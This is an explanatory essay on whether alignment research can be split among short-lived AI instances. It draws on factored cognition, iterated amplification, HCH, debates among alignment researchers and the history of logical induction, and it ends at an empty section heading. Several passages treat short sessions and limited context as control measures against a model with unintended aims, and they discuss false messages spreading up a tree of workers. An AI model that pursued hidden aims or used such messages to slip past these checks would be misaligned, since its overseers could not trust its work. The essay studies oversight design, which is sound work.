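# Can Alignment Research Be Split into Small Tasks for Short-Lived AI Instances?

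## What splitting research among short-lived instances means

Alignment research is the branch of AI research that aims to make AI systems aligned. Paul Christiano, who shaped much of the field's early work, said in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP that an AI system is aligned if it is "trying to do what you want it to do". Researchers look for situations in which models deceive or flatter people, devise training methods to prevent this behaviour, and test whether those methods work. AI models can now do some of this research, so developers have to decide how to organise them. One proposal is to divide the work among many short-lived copies of a model that run in parallel. Each copy gets a small task, sees little of the wider project, and ends after handing in its result.

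The proposal is meant to improve safety. Suppose a model has picked up aims its developers did not intend. A copy that works for an hour on a fragment of a project has less room to pursue those aims than one that runs for months and sees the whole project. It has no later hours to plan for, and it may not know enough about the project to tell which distortions would serve its aims. People can also read, correct or discard its work before the next copy starts. Holden Karnofsky's *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on Cold Takes, expresses a related hope that AI systems with limited aims might still do a great deal of alignment research. A system that wanted power only over the next few hours would have no reason to behave well now in order to gain power later. Karnofsky's limit applies to what a system aims at, whereas the proposal limits how long it runs and how much it sees.

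### Instances, sessions and context

An *instance* is one running copy of an AI model, with its own working memory. A company can run thousands of instances of the same model at once, but they can't share what they work out unless someone builds a way for them to do it. A *session* is one continuous run of an instance, from its first instruction until the instance stops and loses its working memory. *Context* is the instructions, files, notes and earlier steps that an instance can take into account while it works. Every model has a limit on how much context it can hold at a time, called its *context window*.

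A *fresh session* starts with no working memory of earlier sessions and can learn about them only by reading. Artem Bredikhin, a practitioner quoted by InfoQ (2026), says that "every new context window is amnesia". Bredikhin's remedy is to keep the project's state outside the model, in written specifications, compulsory tests and a step-by-step record of changes. A *memory file* is a written record that one session leaves for the next.

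Developers also use fresh sessions for reasons other than safety. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context limit. Engineers added "context resets" to the software that runs the model so that it would finish its work, and the short sessions were a by-product.

### Four properties that can come apart

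The proposal combines four properties: short duration (each session ends soon), narrow scope (each instance is responsible for a small part of the job), little context (each instance sees little information), and many copies running in parallel. A developer can adopt any one of these without the others.

A short session can have a broad task. For example, someone might give a single instance a hundred-page research plan and ask for a verdict within fifteen minutes. A narrow task can also take a long time. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky imagines a "slow but deep" AI that considers hundreds of possibilities before it writes one line of code.

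Having little context is also different from having a narrow scope or a short run. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a person who must answer a question about a document too large to read. The person looks only at small parts of it and passes narrower questions to AI assistants, so the scope is broad although the person sees little of the document. An instance with a small context can also run for a long time, because software can remove old material from its context while it works. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* calls this technique context editing.

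A developer can run copies in parallel without splitting the research into small tasks. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine AI agents side by side at Anthropic in 2026, and each agent carried out the full cycle of research, working for almost ninety hours on average. A developer can also split a project into small tasks and run only one copy at a time. Christiano and colleagues note that each copy can start after the previous one has finished, which helps with tasks that are hard to do in parallel.

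Three of these properties support the safety argument. Short duration limits the time available for a plan, and little context limits the knowledge available for making one. Narrow scope limits how much of the project a single corrupted result can affect. Running many copies at once is meant to recover the output lost to these restrictions. It adds nothing to the safety argument and gives people more work to inspect.

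### Three ways to organise the work

Three arrangements combine the properties in different ways. Under *strict splitting*, each worker sees only a self-contained subtask, one it can do well without knowing the larger task. In a *relay*, fresh sessions work on the same project one after another, and notes carry information between them. In *parallel whole projects*, many agents each do the full research cycle, from idea to analysis.

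| | Length of session | Scope of one worker | What a worker sees | Workers at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict splitting | Short | One self-contained subtask | The subtask and its materials | One or many |
| Relay | Short | The whole project, for one stretch | The aim and the notes of earlier sessions | One |
| Parallel whole projects | Short or long | The whole project | The aim, its own past work, often the findings of others | Many |

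The task of reducing sycophancy shows how much the choice matters. A sycophantic model flatters its users, for example by agreeing when someone confidently states a wrong answer. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) define sycophancy as caving to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth, and include it among the ten alignment failures that they set AI agents to fix. The task is to find a change in training that reduces sycophancy, and to check that the change does no damage elsewhere.

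Under strict splitting, a coordinator, who may be a person or another instance, first divides the task into subtasks whose results can be combined into an answer to the whole (*decomposition*). One worker writes five hundred factual questions, each with its correct answer and a common wrong one. Another receives a question and a wrong answer, and writes a message from a person who believes that answer. A third receives a training program and a data file, runs the program on the file, and returns the trained model. A fourth sees a fact and a reply, and marks whether the reply affirms the fact. None of them needs to know that the project is about flattery. The coordinator then collects the results and judges whether the fix worked (*recombination*). Suppose the trained model has learned to contradict everybody, including users who are right. The worker who marks replies has no reason to report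 a problem, because it sees each reply in isolation. The fault will be found only if the coordinator thought of it beforehand and commissioned a test for it.

In a relay, every session knows what the project is for. The first might read earlier research, choose a method, build the training data and record all this in a memory file. The second reads the file, trains the model, and records that it flatters less but now disputes true statements. The third then adds examples in which the user is right and the model should agree. Each session hands over its code, its data and the updated file. Anything a session notices but doesn't write down is lost. If the first vaguely suspected a problem with some of its examples but left that out of the file, the third would have to discover the problem again. The memory file is the natural thing for overseers to inspect, and they can edit it before the next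 session begins.

When whole projects run in parallel, five agents might each take on the entire flattery problem. One tries new training examples while another changes how training rewards the model's answers. Each trains a model, measures it, works out what went wrong and tries again. It can see its own results and perhaps those the others post on a forum. Each agent hands over a complete method, with a trained model, its scores and an explanation, so nobody has to reassemble fragments. But someone still has to compare the finished projects and understand the best one well enough to trust it. To help with this, Chen and colleagues required each agent to write a "mini-paper" on its method before it trained anything.

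Real systems mix the arrangements. In that same trial, five agents worked in parallel on each alignment failure. Each agent began every new attempt in a fresh session, with a memory file recording what it had tried and how it had scored. Each of the five projects was therefore a relay of short sessions, but the agents knew the aim and could read a survey of the literature, a leaderboard and one another's findings. Success under those conditions is evidence that research can survive frequent restarts, but it provides almost no evidence about workers who see only a fragment.

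### Factored cognition, iterated amplification and HCH

Strict splitting comes from *factored cognition*, a research programme on whether people or machines can do hard thinking through many small, mostly independent tasks. The non-profit Ought named the programme and ran its first experiments. Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts with a thought experiment about the questions you could answer in fifteen minutes with a computer. During those minutes, you can also delegate up to a hundred tasks to fast copies of yourself, each with fifteen minutes of its own. If every copy can call on a hundred more, two levels of delegation supply 10,100 assistants. The question is whether there is anything such a group could not work out, given enough levels.

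In a May 2018 talk, Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought explained how one might set this up with people. Each participant works in a separate workspace that holds one question. They can write notes, reply, or ask sub-questions, which go to other participants in their own workspaces, forming a tree of questions and answers. Material such as a whole novel is too long to put into a question, so participants pass pointers to it, which the recipient can open as needed. Because each workspace has a different person and a limit of about fifteen minutes, no one can build up unrecorded understanding, and participants receive only what others have written down. Ought's 2022 *Factored Cognition* tutorial applies the same reasoning to language models, on the grounds that explicit steps are easier to supervise. Stuhlmüller later wished the talk had defined factored cognition more precisely, as a research question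 about decomposition that is relevant to alignment but does not by itself produce an aligned system.

*Iterated amplification* is a training method built on the same structure. Christiano and colleagues begin with a human expert, H, and a model, X. H receives a question, asks copies of X a series of sub-questions, and composes an answer from their replies. H and the copies together should do somewhat better than X alone, so X trains on the team's answers. H then consults the improved X, the team becomes better still, and the cycle repeats. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) summarizes the method as repeatedly training a model M to imitate a human who has access to M.

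Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, the model must work out where an item lands after a fixed shuffle of up to 64 items is repeated many times. To find its position after 2k shuffles, one can ask where it lands after k, then where an item starting there lands after k more. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as when it trained directly on correct answers. But a hand-written program split the problems in place of a human, and the researchers acknowledge that the results do not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

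The ideal version of the method, with no limit on the number of rounds, is *HCH*, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", which Christiano had described in 2016. It is an imaginary tree of people who each answer a small question by consulting copies of themselves. The person at the top can ask questions of a machine that replies exactly as that person would if they also had the machine. The copy inside the machine therefore consults another copy, and so on without end. Nobody could build such a tree, but Christiano offered it as a precise way to specify what a person would conclude after much more thought than one person can manage. He left open how closely any real system could match it.

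Iterated amplification uses decomposition to train a model. The decomposition can be slow and wasteful, because a team of copies that does only ten per cent better than one copy still gives the model something to learn from, and the trained model can treat a problem as a whole. When short-lived instances split up alignment research, there is no later training stage. Their combined output is the research, so whatever is lost in dividing the work stays lost unless someone recovers it when recombining the results.

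The newer proposal therefore raises the same question that Stuhlmüller posed for Ought in 2018, which is whether many brief contributions can match the ability of one person who works on a problem over time. In principle a tree of workspaces can run any algorithm, but workers who each have a few minutes may not find the right one. Stuhlmüller's example of a hard case was an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A reader who has solved the earlier exercises comes to it with concepts and habits that took weeks to form. Fifteen-minute workers would need all of that written out explicitly, and Stuhlmüller said it was not entirely clear how to do this.

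## The case that research can be split

Defenders of splitting claim that a group can become capable of work that none of its members could do alone, as long as it gains a little ability each time it grows. None of them believes that one worker could master half a mathematics textbook in fifteen minutes.

### Repeating a small gain

Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016) illustrates the idea with a toy example. A weak question-answering system, A, cannot answer whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water, but a person with twenty seconds can work out the answer by asking it other questions. The person asks how solubility is measured, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), and how much sugar does (2 kilograms), then concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. The person and A together form a better system, which Christiano writes as A⁺.

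The person can then repeat the step with A⁺ in place of A. If each worker can pass one subquestion to each of two new workers, round n adds 2ⁿ workers, so the tenth round adds 1,024 and the twentieth adds about a million. Iterated amplification avoids running this whole tree by training a new model to replace the team after each round. A laboratory that divides research among short-lived instances must run every worker, about two million for twenty rounds, so it can use only the first few rounds of this growth.

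Each round relies on the assumption that a team of model copies does better than a single copy. Christiano and colleagues call this their key assumption, and defend it with the example of a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. A single copy would have to make a snap judgement. In a team, one copy can compare the designs' usefulness, another their costs, and a third can look for risks. Each can delegate further, so the copy estimating maintenance costs might list the kinds of maintenance and ask other copies to estimate each one. A final copy that reads all these answers should judge better than one that hasn't seen them.

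That is plausible for public transport, where planners already know roughly which questions to ask. The standard is also low when the aim is to train a model, since any improvement will do. It is higher for a laboratory that splits up research, because its ten instances need to do better than one instance that works ten times as long, or at least come close enough that the gain in safety is worth the loss.

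The gain from adding workers also has to continue as the team grows. A team of three may beat one worker even if a team of two thousand does no better than a team of one thousand. Christiano has agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expects that even people who each work only briefly would eventually converge on good enough answers.

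*Capability amplification* offers a way to make this hope precise. A level of ability is *reachable* if repeated rounds of amplification can lead to it from the starting point. An *obstruction* is a dividing line such that amplifying a system below it never produces one as good as any above it. If a level of ability is unreachable, an obstruction must lie between it and the starting point.

Christiano suggested that one task that might resist splitting is writing a good textbook on general relativity with workers who each have one day and have never learned calculus. Perhaps nothing could teach such a person the theory in a day. The understanding would then have to be spread across many workers, who would somehow have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano proposed giving workers a large shared memory and letting them run programs on it, but still called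 this a hard problem. The example is somewhat less persuasive now, because a present-day language model has already learned general relativity in training before any session starts. But the same difficulty arises with any idea that a research project develops for itself, because that idea can't be in the model's training data.

Finally, errors must not accumulate faster than the gains. In the puzzle experiments of Christiano and colleagues, a team answering questions at one level was slightly less accurate than the model was at the level below, because each answer relied on several others being right. If every worker is right 99 per cent of the time and any mistake spoils the result, a tree five rounds deep, with 63 workers, has a 53 per cent chance of success. At ten rounds, with 2,047 workers, the chance is about one in a billion.

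Checking can improve these odds. The program that split up the puzzles returned a question mark whenever the replies were inconsistent. A research coordinator could give the same subquestion to several instances and compare their answers. Comparing answers works best when the instances make different mistakes, which is less likely when they are copies of one model.

### Why copies might cooperate better than people

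Large human organisations are a discouraging precedent for splitting up research. In a 2022 essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth likened HCH, an endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves, to an infinite bureaucracy. He argued that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen employees knows how badly people split up mental work. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that copies of an AI model would differ from office workers in their aims, how they coordinate and how many of them there are.

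Shah argued that people in a bureaucracy often don't share its goals, whereas copies of a model could all be trying to do the task. Wentworth asked why that would hold for models trained to imitate people. He thought that most bureaucrats are decent and want to help, and that their institutions fail anyway because of which messages people pass on. A worker deep in the tree might drop the assigned question and report that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is gripping enough, each reader will pass it upwards whether or not it is true. A vast tree would produce many such messages and promote the most gripping ones. Shah agreed that this could become a major problem, but saw no strong evidence that it makes teams useless. He added that even if the copies had ordinary human desires, they would have less office politics because they are identical.

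Workers with the same aims can still lack information about one another. Wentworth had worked at start-ups where about twenty people mostly shared the same goals but still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant in the discussion described a shared house early in the pandemic, where the residents trusted one another to be honest but spent hours each week negotiating which risks people could take. They solved this by charging one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection. The residents already had goodwill toward one another, but the charge let them see how much their choices burdened the others.

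Shared aims are also a risk for short-lived instances. If a model has picked up aims its developers did not intend, every copy has them. Shah was describing a model that is really trying to do its task, and he thought producing one was the hard part. His point supports the claim that a team of copies can be capable, but not the claim that splitting the work makes an untrustworthy model safe.

Wentworth more readily accepted the argument about coordination. In a human organisation, every employee has to learn the procedures, so the cost of an elaborate procedure grows with the number of employees. With copies of a single model, developers can work out a procedure once and give it to all of them, so the same budget can fund a much more sophisticated one. Wentworth had some doubt about how much this would help in practice. He also replied that if so much depends on the procedure, it should be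 central to the proposals and people should already be testing it on human teams. He knew of nobody except Ought who had done anything like that.

The two disagreed most about scale. Shah observed that after a hundred rounds with two subquestions each, the tree approximates a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) workers, which could use strategies no human organisation has been able to try. Wentworth answered that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend any scheme by supposing that everything changes at an enormous size. Shah then agreed that size is a reason for optimism only if a small organisation at least slightly beats an individual, a medium one beats a small one, and so on. Amplification already needs this repeated gain, so scale does not add a separate argument.

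Someone in the discussion also pointed out that large organisations have to follow outside rules that small teams can ignore, and that AI teams would presumably escape this. Another suggestion was that safety measures, such as requiring AI workers to keep their reasoning readable, might burden them in a similar way. Shah was unsure whether that requirement would. He mostly rejected a separate worry that people's feedback on the reasoning would be as clumsy as outside rules, because developers would pay close attention to how they gave it. A limit on how long an instance runs might also burden workers, and how much it would do so is in dispute.

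Shah and Wentworth disagreed less when they pictured teams of themselves. Shah thought a coalition of Shahs would do much better than one, provided they had time to get used to a procedure and adapt it. Wentworth thought a small team of Wentworths would do "way better" than he does alone. He expected a larger group to do fine too, mainly because it would end up using only a few of its members. He imagined that, with more freedom to organise themselves, they would form many small teams that worked together in person, shared findings on forums and offered bounties for solving problems. This looks more like running whole projects in parallel than strict splitting. Both men were imagining colleagues who get to know the work, so their agreement is weak evidence about a worker who sees one fragment for ten minutes.

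### Short work is easier to learn from and to judge

Another argument for short tasks is that developers need many examples of people working to train a model to work as people do, and it is far easier to collect a million examples of ten-minute work than a million of ten-year work. The only concrete way Ought knew to turn deliberation into training data was to record people taking explicit steps in narrow contexts.

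In Christiano and colleagues' puzzles, training directly on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. With amplification, the model needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question and combine the replies, depending on the puzzle, but used about twice as much computation per question. They expect realistic tasks to need many more examples, but think learning to split problems will generally still take fewer than learning to solve them, because splitting a problem with help is easier than solving it without help.

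Short work is also easier to judge. Training a model on the long-term results of transport designs means waiting ten years for each result, whereas a supervisor can check a ten-minute cost estimate the same day. Ought draws a related distinction between process-based systems, in which people supervise the reasoning steps, and outcome-based systems, in which they supervise only the final result.

The argument about collecting examples is weaker now than it was in 2018. Language models learn from existing text, including papers that took a year to think through. Developers can use these papers without having recorded the work behind them, although the papers usually leave out the false starts. The argument about judging still applies directly to short-lived instances. A person can read an hour's work before the next session begins, though checking every piece may not amount to checking the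 whole.

### Shah's forecast and what the optimists should expect

Optimists did not expect every form of splitting to work. In 2018, Ought had programmers take ten-minute turns on mathematical programming puzzles, each continuing from the previous programmer's notes and code. Before anyone had played, Shah predicted that one hard puzzle, about cubes, would take the relay more than fifty times as long as it would take him alone. That would be over 250 hours of work, or 1,500 turns. He suspected that the players would never solve it unless one of them was an expert who could do so alone in under ten minutes.

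He reasoned that even if one of two copies of himself knew the answer, it would struggle to explain it to the other. He was more hopeful about a puzzle that takes one person 45 minutes, because the fifth player might ignore the first four players' notes, work out the answer alone and leave instructions for later players to carry out. The relay went badly, and Wentworth congratulated him on his correct prediction.

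Shah said in 2022 that he would have been significantly more optimistic if each player had had thirty minutes, even on somewhat harder puzzles. He could find no record of having said so before the experiment, so this counts for less than his written forecast. But the extra time could matter. If a player needs eight minutes to read the puzzle and the notes, a ten-minute turn leaves two minutes for progress, while a thirty-minute turn leaves twenty-two. An AI instance reads much faster than a person, so it is more likely to be limited by how much the notes convey and how much it can hold in its context window.

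If the optimists are right, several instances should beat one, and the advantage should persist as the team grows. If it disappears after the first few workers, the gain does not recur and the amplification argument fails for that kind of work. Teams with a well-tested procedure should clearly outperform teams that improvise. Longer sessions should help a lot until a worker has time to read the notes and make progress. After that they should help much less, because several sessions with good notes should do nearly as well as one long session. If research quality instead keeps rising with every hour a single instance spends on a problem, the instance is probably building up an understanding that the notes don't capture.

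Failures by strangers taking ten-minute turns are only weak evidence against this view. Shah predicted them, and he recalled that Ought had deliberately concentrated on the hardest cases to find where factored cognition was weakest. Much stronger evidence would be copies of a capable model failing at research despite having ample context and a procedure that their developers had already refined.

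## The case that alignment research resists splitting

In 2022, John Wentworth argued that a plan to solve alignment by splitting all of it into small tasks fails if even one essential subproblem cannot be divided without missing a crucial consideration. Alignment involves a great many subproblems, and workers following such a plan have to split them again and again until the pieces are small enough. Wentworth did not dispute that some problems split well. Assembly lines divide physical work into small steps, and a competitive market divides production among firms that know little about one another.

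On this view, a long list of successes proves little, because a group that splits 98 out of 100 subproblems still has no answer if the other two are essential. One critic objected that groups obviously achieve things individuals can't, and that almost every start-up that sells for more than $100 million has over a hundred employees. Wentworth replied that a hundred people can do more in a month than one person because they put in a hundred times the hours, but that the test of splitting is whether they can do it without any one of them doing a large chunk of the work.

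### What a worker misses by seeing one piece

An engineer in the same discussion said from experience that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could alone, but they have to keep explaining things to each other until their knowledge of the project overlaps heavily. The engineer often sketched algorithms, read laser and chip specifications, and worked out what customers needed, without being the best person at any of these jobs. Sometimes the best solution to a laser problem was a different algorithm, and sometimes a chip problem went away once someone realised that the customer needed something else. The engineer expected the project to collapse if the ten people were replaced with a hundred, each spending a tenth of the time.

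Under strict splitting, an instance asked to find a laser that meets a specification can find one or report that none exists, but it can't discover that the specification is unnecessary. Similarly, an instance asked to improve a test for deception might spend hours on it when the fault is in training data that another instance is preparing.

The best reply is that a laboratory can give the few subproblems that resist splitting to people, or to instances with longer sessions and more context. This answers Wentworth's argument as he stated it, but someone has to recognise those subproblems in advance. A worker who has missed a crucial consideration usually doesn't know it, and hands in work that looks finished. These subproblems may also include the most sensitive decisions, such as which dangers to test for, and these are where developers would least want to relax the limits on a model they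 don't trust. If people make those decisions instead, their time limits how fast the whole project can go. A laboratory could handle a few such subproblems more easily than hundreds, but Wentworth's argument doesn't include an estimate of the number.

### Coordination as the scarce resource

Wentworth thinks organisations split work badly because coordination is in short supply. In *Coordination as a Scarce Resource*, he describes a car dealership whose marketing department advertises particular cars without the sales staff knowing which ones, so the sales staff are confused when a customer rings about one. The two departments rarely talk, and the sales staff would need the information in a form they can use. Wentworth cites the pay of managers, entrepreneurs and property developers as evidence that such problems are widespread and costly. These people mainly coordinate others, and they tend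 to earn more when the coordination is more complicated.

High pay shows that coordination is scarce among people, which is only partly relevant to AI. In another of Wentworth's examples, econometricians have methods that would probably help biologists with large data sets, but the two groups rarely meet and use different words for the same things. These barriers matter less for a language model trained on both literatures. It would still face the dealership's problem, which concerns facts that arise during the work.

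Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, supported Shah's point about shared aims by noting that economic models of wasteful firms and markets depend on people having different interests. Wentworth thought that even workers with the same aims would struggle with *credit assignment*, or working out which contributions made a result good or bad. Wei Dai answered that people in organisations have reasons to claim undeserved credit, so we can't tell from their record how hard the task would be for workers without those motives. Neither had direct evidence about AI copies. But if twenty instances prepare a model's training data and the model then misbehaves, someone has to trace the fault even if all twenty were honest.

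Another participant suggested spending 90 or even 99 per cent of the work on coordination and oversight. No human company could afford that, but copies of a model are cheap. Wentworth replied that the copies would have to design the oversight themselves, and that designing it is about as hard as solving alignment.

The economist Phil Trammell has since given a more optimistic account of coordination among AI systems in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He notes that new instances can start with identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and identical context, and can share code and experiment logs without years of education. He thinks the change from human to AI researchers could therefore greatly increase how many can usefully work at once. He still expects a limit, because in his model useful research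 effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current methods can divide, coordinate and recombine. Once a laboratory has as much effort as its methods can handle, adding instances achieves nothing until it finds better ways to organise them, which is itself a research problem.

Much of the advantage Trammell describes comes from giving instances the same context. A laboratory that withholds context from instances for safety reasons gives up part of that advantage.

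### Persuasive messages in a large tree

Wentworth's worry about gripping but false messages becomes more serious as the tree grows. If 1,024 workers at the bottom each have a 1 per cent chance of producing such a message, about ten will. If every reader then passes on the most gripping reply they receive, one of those messages will almost certainly reach the top, whereas a person who consulted a single worker would have only a 1 per cent chance of being misled.

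Now suppose each reader has an even chance of spotting a false message and dropping it. A false message from the bottom must get past ten readers, so it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the top. The chance that at least one of the ten false messages gets through falls to about 1 per cent. But copies of one model tend to share their mistakes, so an argument that fools the first reader may well fool the other nine.

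Wentworth thought ordinary habits would make the problem worse. People tend to leave out evidence against their own answers, often without meaning to, which makes those answers more convincing and more likely to spread. When a result turns out wrong, a worker who plausibly blames another part of the tree is also more likely to be believed.

Another participant asked whether it would help to give the workers a laboratory so they could test many of their answers. Wentworth said he would be a lot more optimistic with experiments, though he expected people to avoid or bury tests they thought would prove them wrong. A coordinator can reduce that risk by choosing the tests before the work starts and giving them to different workers. Testing works well for much of alignment research, where people can train a model and measure what it does. It helps less when the result is an argument about how a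 future, more capable model will behave, since nobody can run that experiment yet.

### Whether researchers stack

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, made a different argument in 2023. He said alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", meaning that a team four times as large doesn't finish in about a quarter of the time. Each new researcher with a promising vision tends to start work in a new direction. In Soares's view, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano gain nothing from each other's research programmes, and Wentworth's arrival didn't really speed up either of them. He thought assistants and good support might make one such person twice as fast. Soares had tried several ways of getting leading researchers to work in the same direction and had failed, though he allowed that others might succeed.

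He illustrated the worry with what he called a crappy toy model. If every researcher's approach took exactly 30 years to succeed, adding researchers would never produce a solution sooner than 30 years after the first researcher started.

Several readers objected to the fixed 30 years. One pointed out that if success can come at any time and each path takes 30 years on average, then the first success among ten independent paths takes only three years on average, which is as good as perfect stacking. Another noted that many attempts can help a great deal even though each needs some minimum time. Suppose every path takes at least 20 years, plus another ten on average. Ten paths cut the average wait for the first success from 30 years to 21, and a hundred paths cut it only to 20.1. The disagreement is therefore largely about how long that minimum is. Soares acknowledged that real paths differ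 in length and that extra people help at least a little.

The same calculation assumes that the paths differ. Human researchers who refuse to stack at least explore in many directions, whereas copies of one model may all explore in the same direction. Trammell says that AI instances currently have highly correlated biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make instances more varied, because neural networks are easier to alter than brains.

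### Work that has to happen in sequence

In another essay, Soares separated alignment research that many people can do at once from research that takes years of sequential work. His clearest example of the first kind was a large number of people studying how an AI system thinks, using good tools to see inside it. More generally, he thought research close to observing how current systems behave is easier to do in parallel. His examples of the second kind were developing a theory of how minds work and finding the right concepts to describe them. He compared this to general relativity, which he doubted anyone could have produced without spending years rebuilding the relevant ideas. Sometimes a field may need a new generation of researchers who learn a flawed framework well enough to see its problems and are young enough to replace it.

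Soares supposed, for illustration, that alignment needs 25 years of work that must be done in sequence, and that AI with human-level general ability is 26 years away. Research that brings such AI two years closer would leave only 24 years, which is too few, even if it also completes 900 researcher-years of the work that people can do in parallel. He considered 25 years optimistic for a field that has to replace its basic concepts several times.

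One reply to this argument is that AI systems can work faster. In one hypothetical about automated research, an instance thinks 50 times as fast as a person, so it could get through 25 years of thinking in six months. On a pessimistic assumption from the same discussion, using 50 times as many workers instead would make research only about five times as fast. But Trammell points out that training runs and experiments contain steps that must wait for earlier steps, and that more chips allow more experiments at once without making each one shorter. If five of the 25 years were spent on such waiting, the fast instance would still need nearly five and a half years.

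Speed also weakens one reason for keeping sessions short, which is that a short session leaves the instance little time to plan. An instance that thinks 50 times as fast as a person does more than a working week of thinking in an hour, though the hour is still short for the people who check the result.

Sequential work doesn't necessarily need one long-lived worker. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2026) uses complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, to argue that some problems need a chain of steps, each depending on the one before. A relay of short sessions can work through such a chain if each session saves its results. Soares's argument therefore counts against replacing years of sequential work with many simultaneous workers. It counts against a relay only if notes can't record everything researchers have learned.

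### The example of logical induction

MIRI's work on logical induction shows how researchers can solve the parts of a problem separately and still lack a solution to the whole. The problem was how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that one hasn't had time to work out. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A, and in logic every statement implies every true statement. So if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfect reasoner must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating it.

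MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) describes two things a good reasoner should do. It should respect logical relationships between statements before it can prove the statements themselves. For example, if a program can't output both an odd and an even number, the probabilities of the two should add up to no more than 1 before anyone runs the program. The reasoner should also learn from frequencies, for example by giving a probability of about 10 per cent to a distant digit of π being a 7. MIRI had a method for each problem, but neither seemed to help with the other problem, and the two methods looked hard to reconcile.

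In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Scott Garrabrant, who led the work, describes how he combined the two results. In March 2015 he found an ugly method that handled frequencies. He soon had a second algorithm, based on work by Abram Demski, whose probabilities became logically consistent in the limit. He then spent roughly ten months trying to get both results at once. He defined an intermediate goal, which his colleague Benya Fallenstein reached by modifying Demski's method, and he improved his own method for frequencies twice. In February 2016, while walking to work, he noticed that both properties were special cases of a single condition on a betting market. He and Jessica Taylor proved the main results that day.

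In this market, each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The price of each share is the probability the reasoner assigns to the statement. Suppose the reasoner prices "the output is odd" at 60 cents and "the output is even" at 60 cents. A trader can sell both shares for $1.20 and pay out at most $1, making at least 20 cents. If the reasoner prices "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents for digit after digit, a trader who keeps selling will pay out $1 about one time in ten and make 20 cents a share on average. The condition is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and limited possible losses can make unlimited profits. A reasoner that meets it must eventually stop making either mistake.

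*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm built to meet this condition. It has two parts: one combines a growing collection of traders into a single super-trader, and the other sets prices at which the super-trader can make almost no profit. Neither part was designed specifically to respect logical relationships or learn frequencies. The paper lists seventeen properties that people had wanted from such a method. The researchers designed theirs to have only two, that a computer can run it and that traders can't exploit it, and then proved that ten others follow.

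A coordinator who had assigned one property to each worker would have received good answers with no way to combine them. Some of the seventeen properties can't occur together. For instance, no computable method can be logically consistent in the limit and also become certain of every general claim as it sees all the examples. A worker assigned only one of these properties would have had no reason to notice the conflict.

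The finished result is much easier to divide. Garrabrant and colleagues give separate theorems and proofs for the different properties, so readers could split up the checking. The list of properties describes well what a solution must do, but it turned out to be a poor guide to building one.

The same history also offers some support for splitting. The partial methods showed that each property was achievable and made precise what the final method had to achieve. Garrabrant also used a lemma that Taylor had proved for a separate project, so a self-contained piece of work was useful elsewhere. He could notice that two properties were special cases of one condition only because both had been stated precisely. But he had also worked on both for months, and nobody knows whether a newcomer with good notes would have seen the connection. Giving the old notes to a current model would be a poor test,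 because its training data probably includes the answer. Logical induction is also only one case, so it can't show how often research problems behave this way.

### What the sceptics should expect

If the sceptics are right, adding short-lived instances should help most with tasks people already know how to divide, such as running many versions of an experiment. It should help least when the project needs a new concept, because the additional instances should mostly rediscover the same ideas or produce partial answers that don't fit together. When work fails, it should often be because the pieces don't combine properly, even though each one passed its own check. The teams that succeed should be those whose members each learn a great deal about the whole project, so that they work less and less like workers under strict splitting.

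Trammell suggests an experiment that could test part of this. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. They could see when extra agents start duplicating one another's work, and whether better coordination tools delay that point. For alignment, they would also need to try problems that nobody has yet defined well, because the sceptics expect those to resist splitting. The strongest evidence against the sceptics would be a useful new concept from a team of fresh sessions where neither an instance nor a human coordinator had worked on the whole problem for long.

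## The view that it depends on whether results can be scored

Some people take a position between the optimists and the sceptics. They think research splits well wherever a quick and trusted test can accept or reject each piece. Suppose a coordinator asks a thousand instances to find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is a certain 200-digit number. Checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. The coordinator doesn't need to trust an instance or know how it found the pair, because a wrong pair fails the test. The instances can also do the task without knowing what the numbers are for. Workers on most projects need shared context so that their pieces fit together, but here the test is enough to ensure that.

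If checking a piece of work takes as long as producing it, the coordinator gains little by delegating. A test that lets errors through is also a problem, especially when most attempts fail. Suppose 4,000 instances each attempt a hard problem and 400 succeed. If the test passes every right answer and one in twenty wrong answers, the coordinator receives 400 right answers and 180 wrong ones, with no way to tell them apart.

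### Crisp, fuzzy and conceptual work

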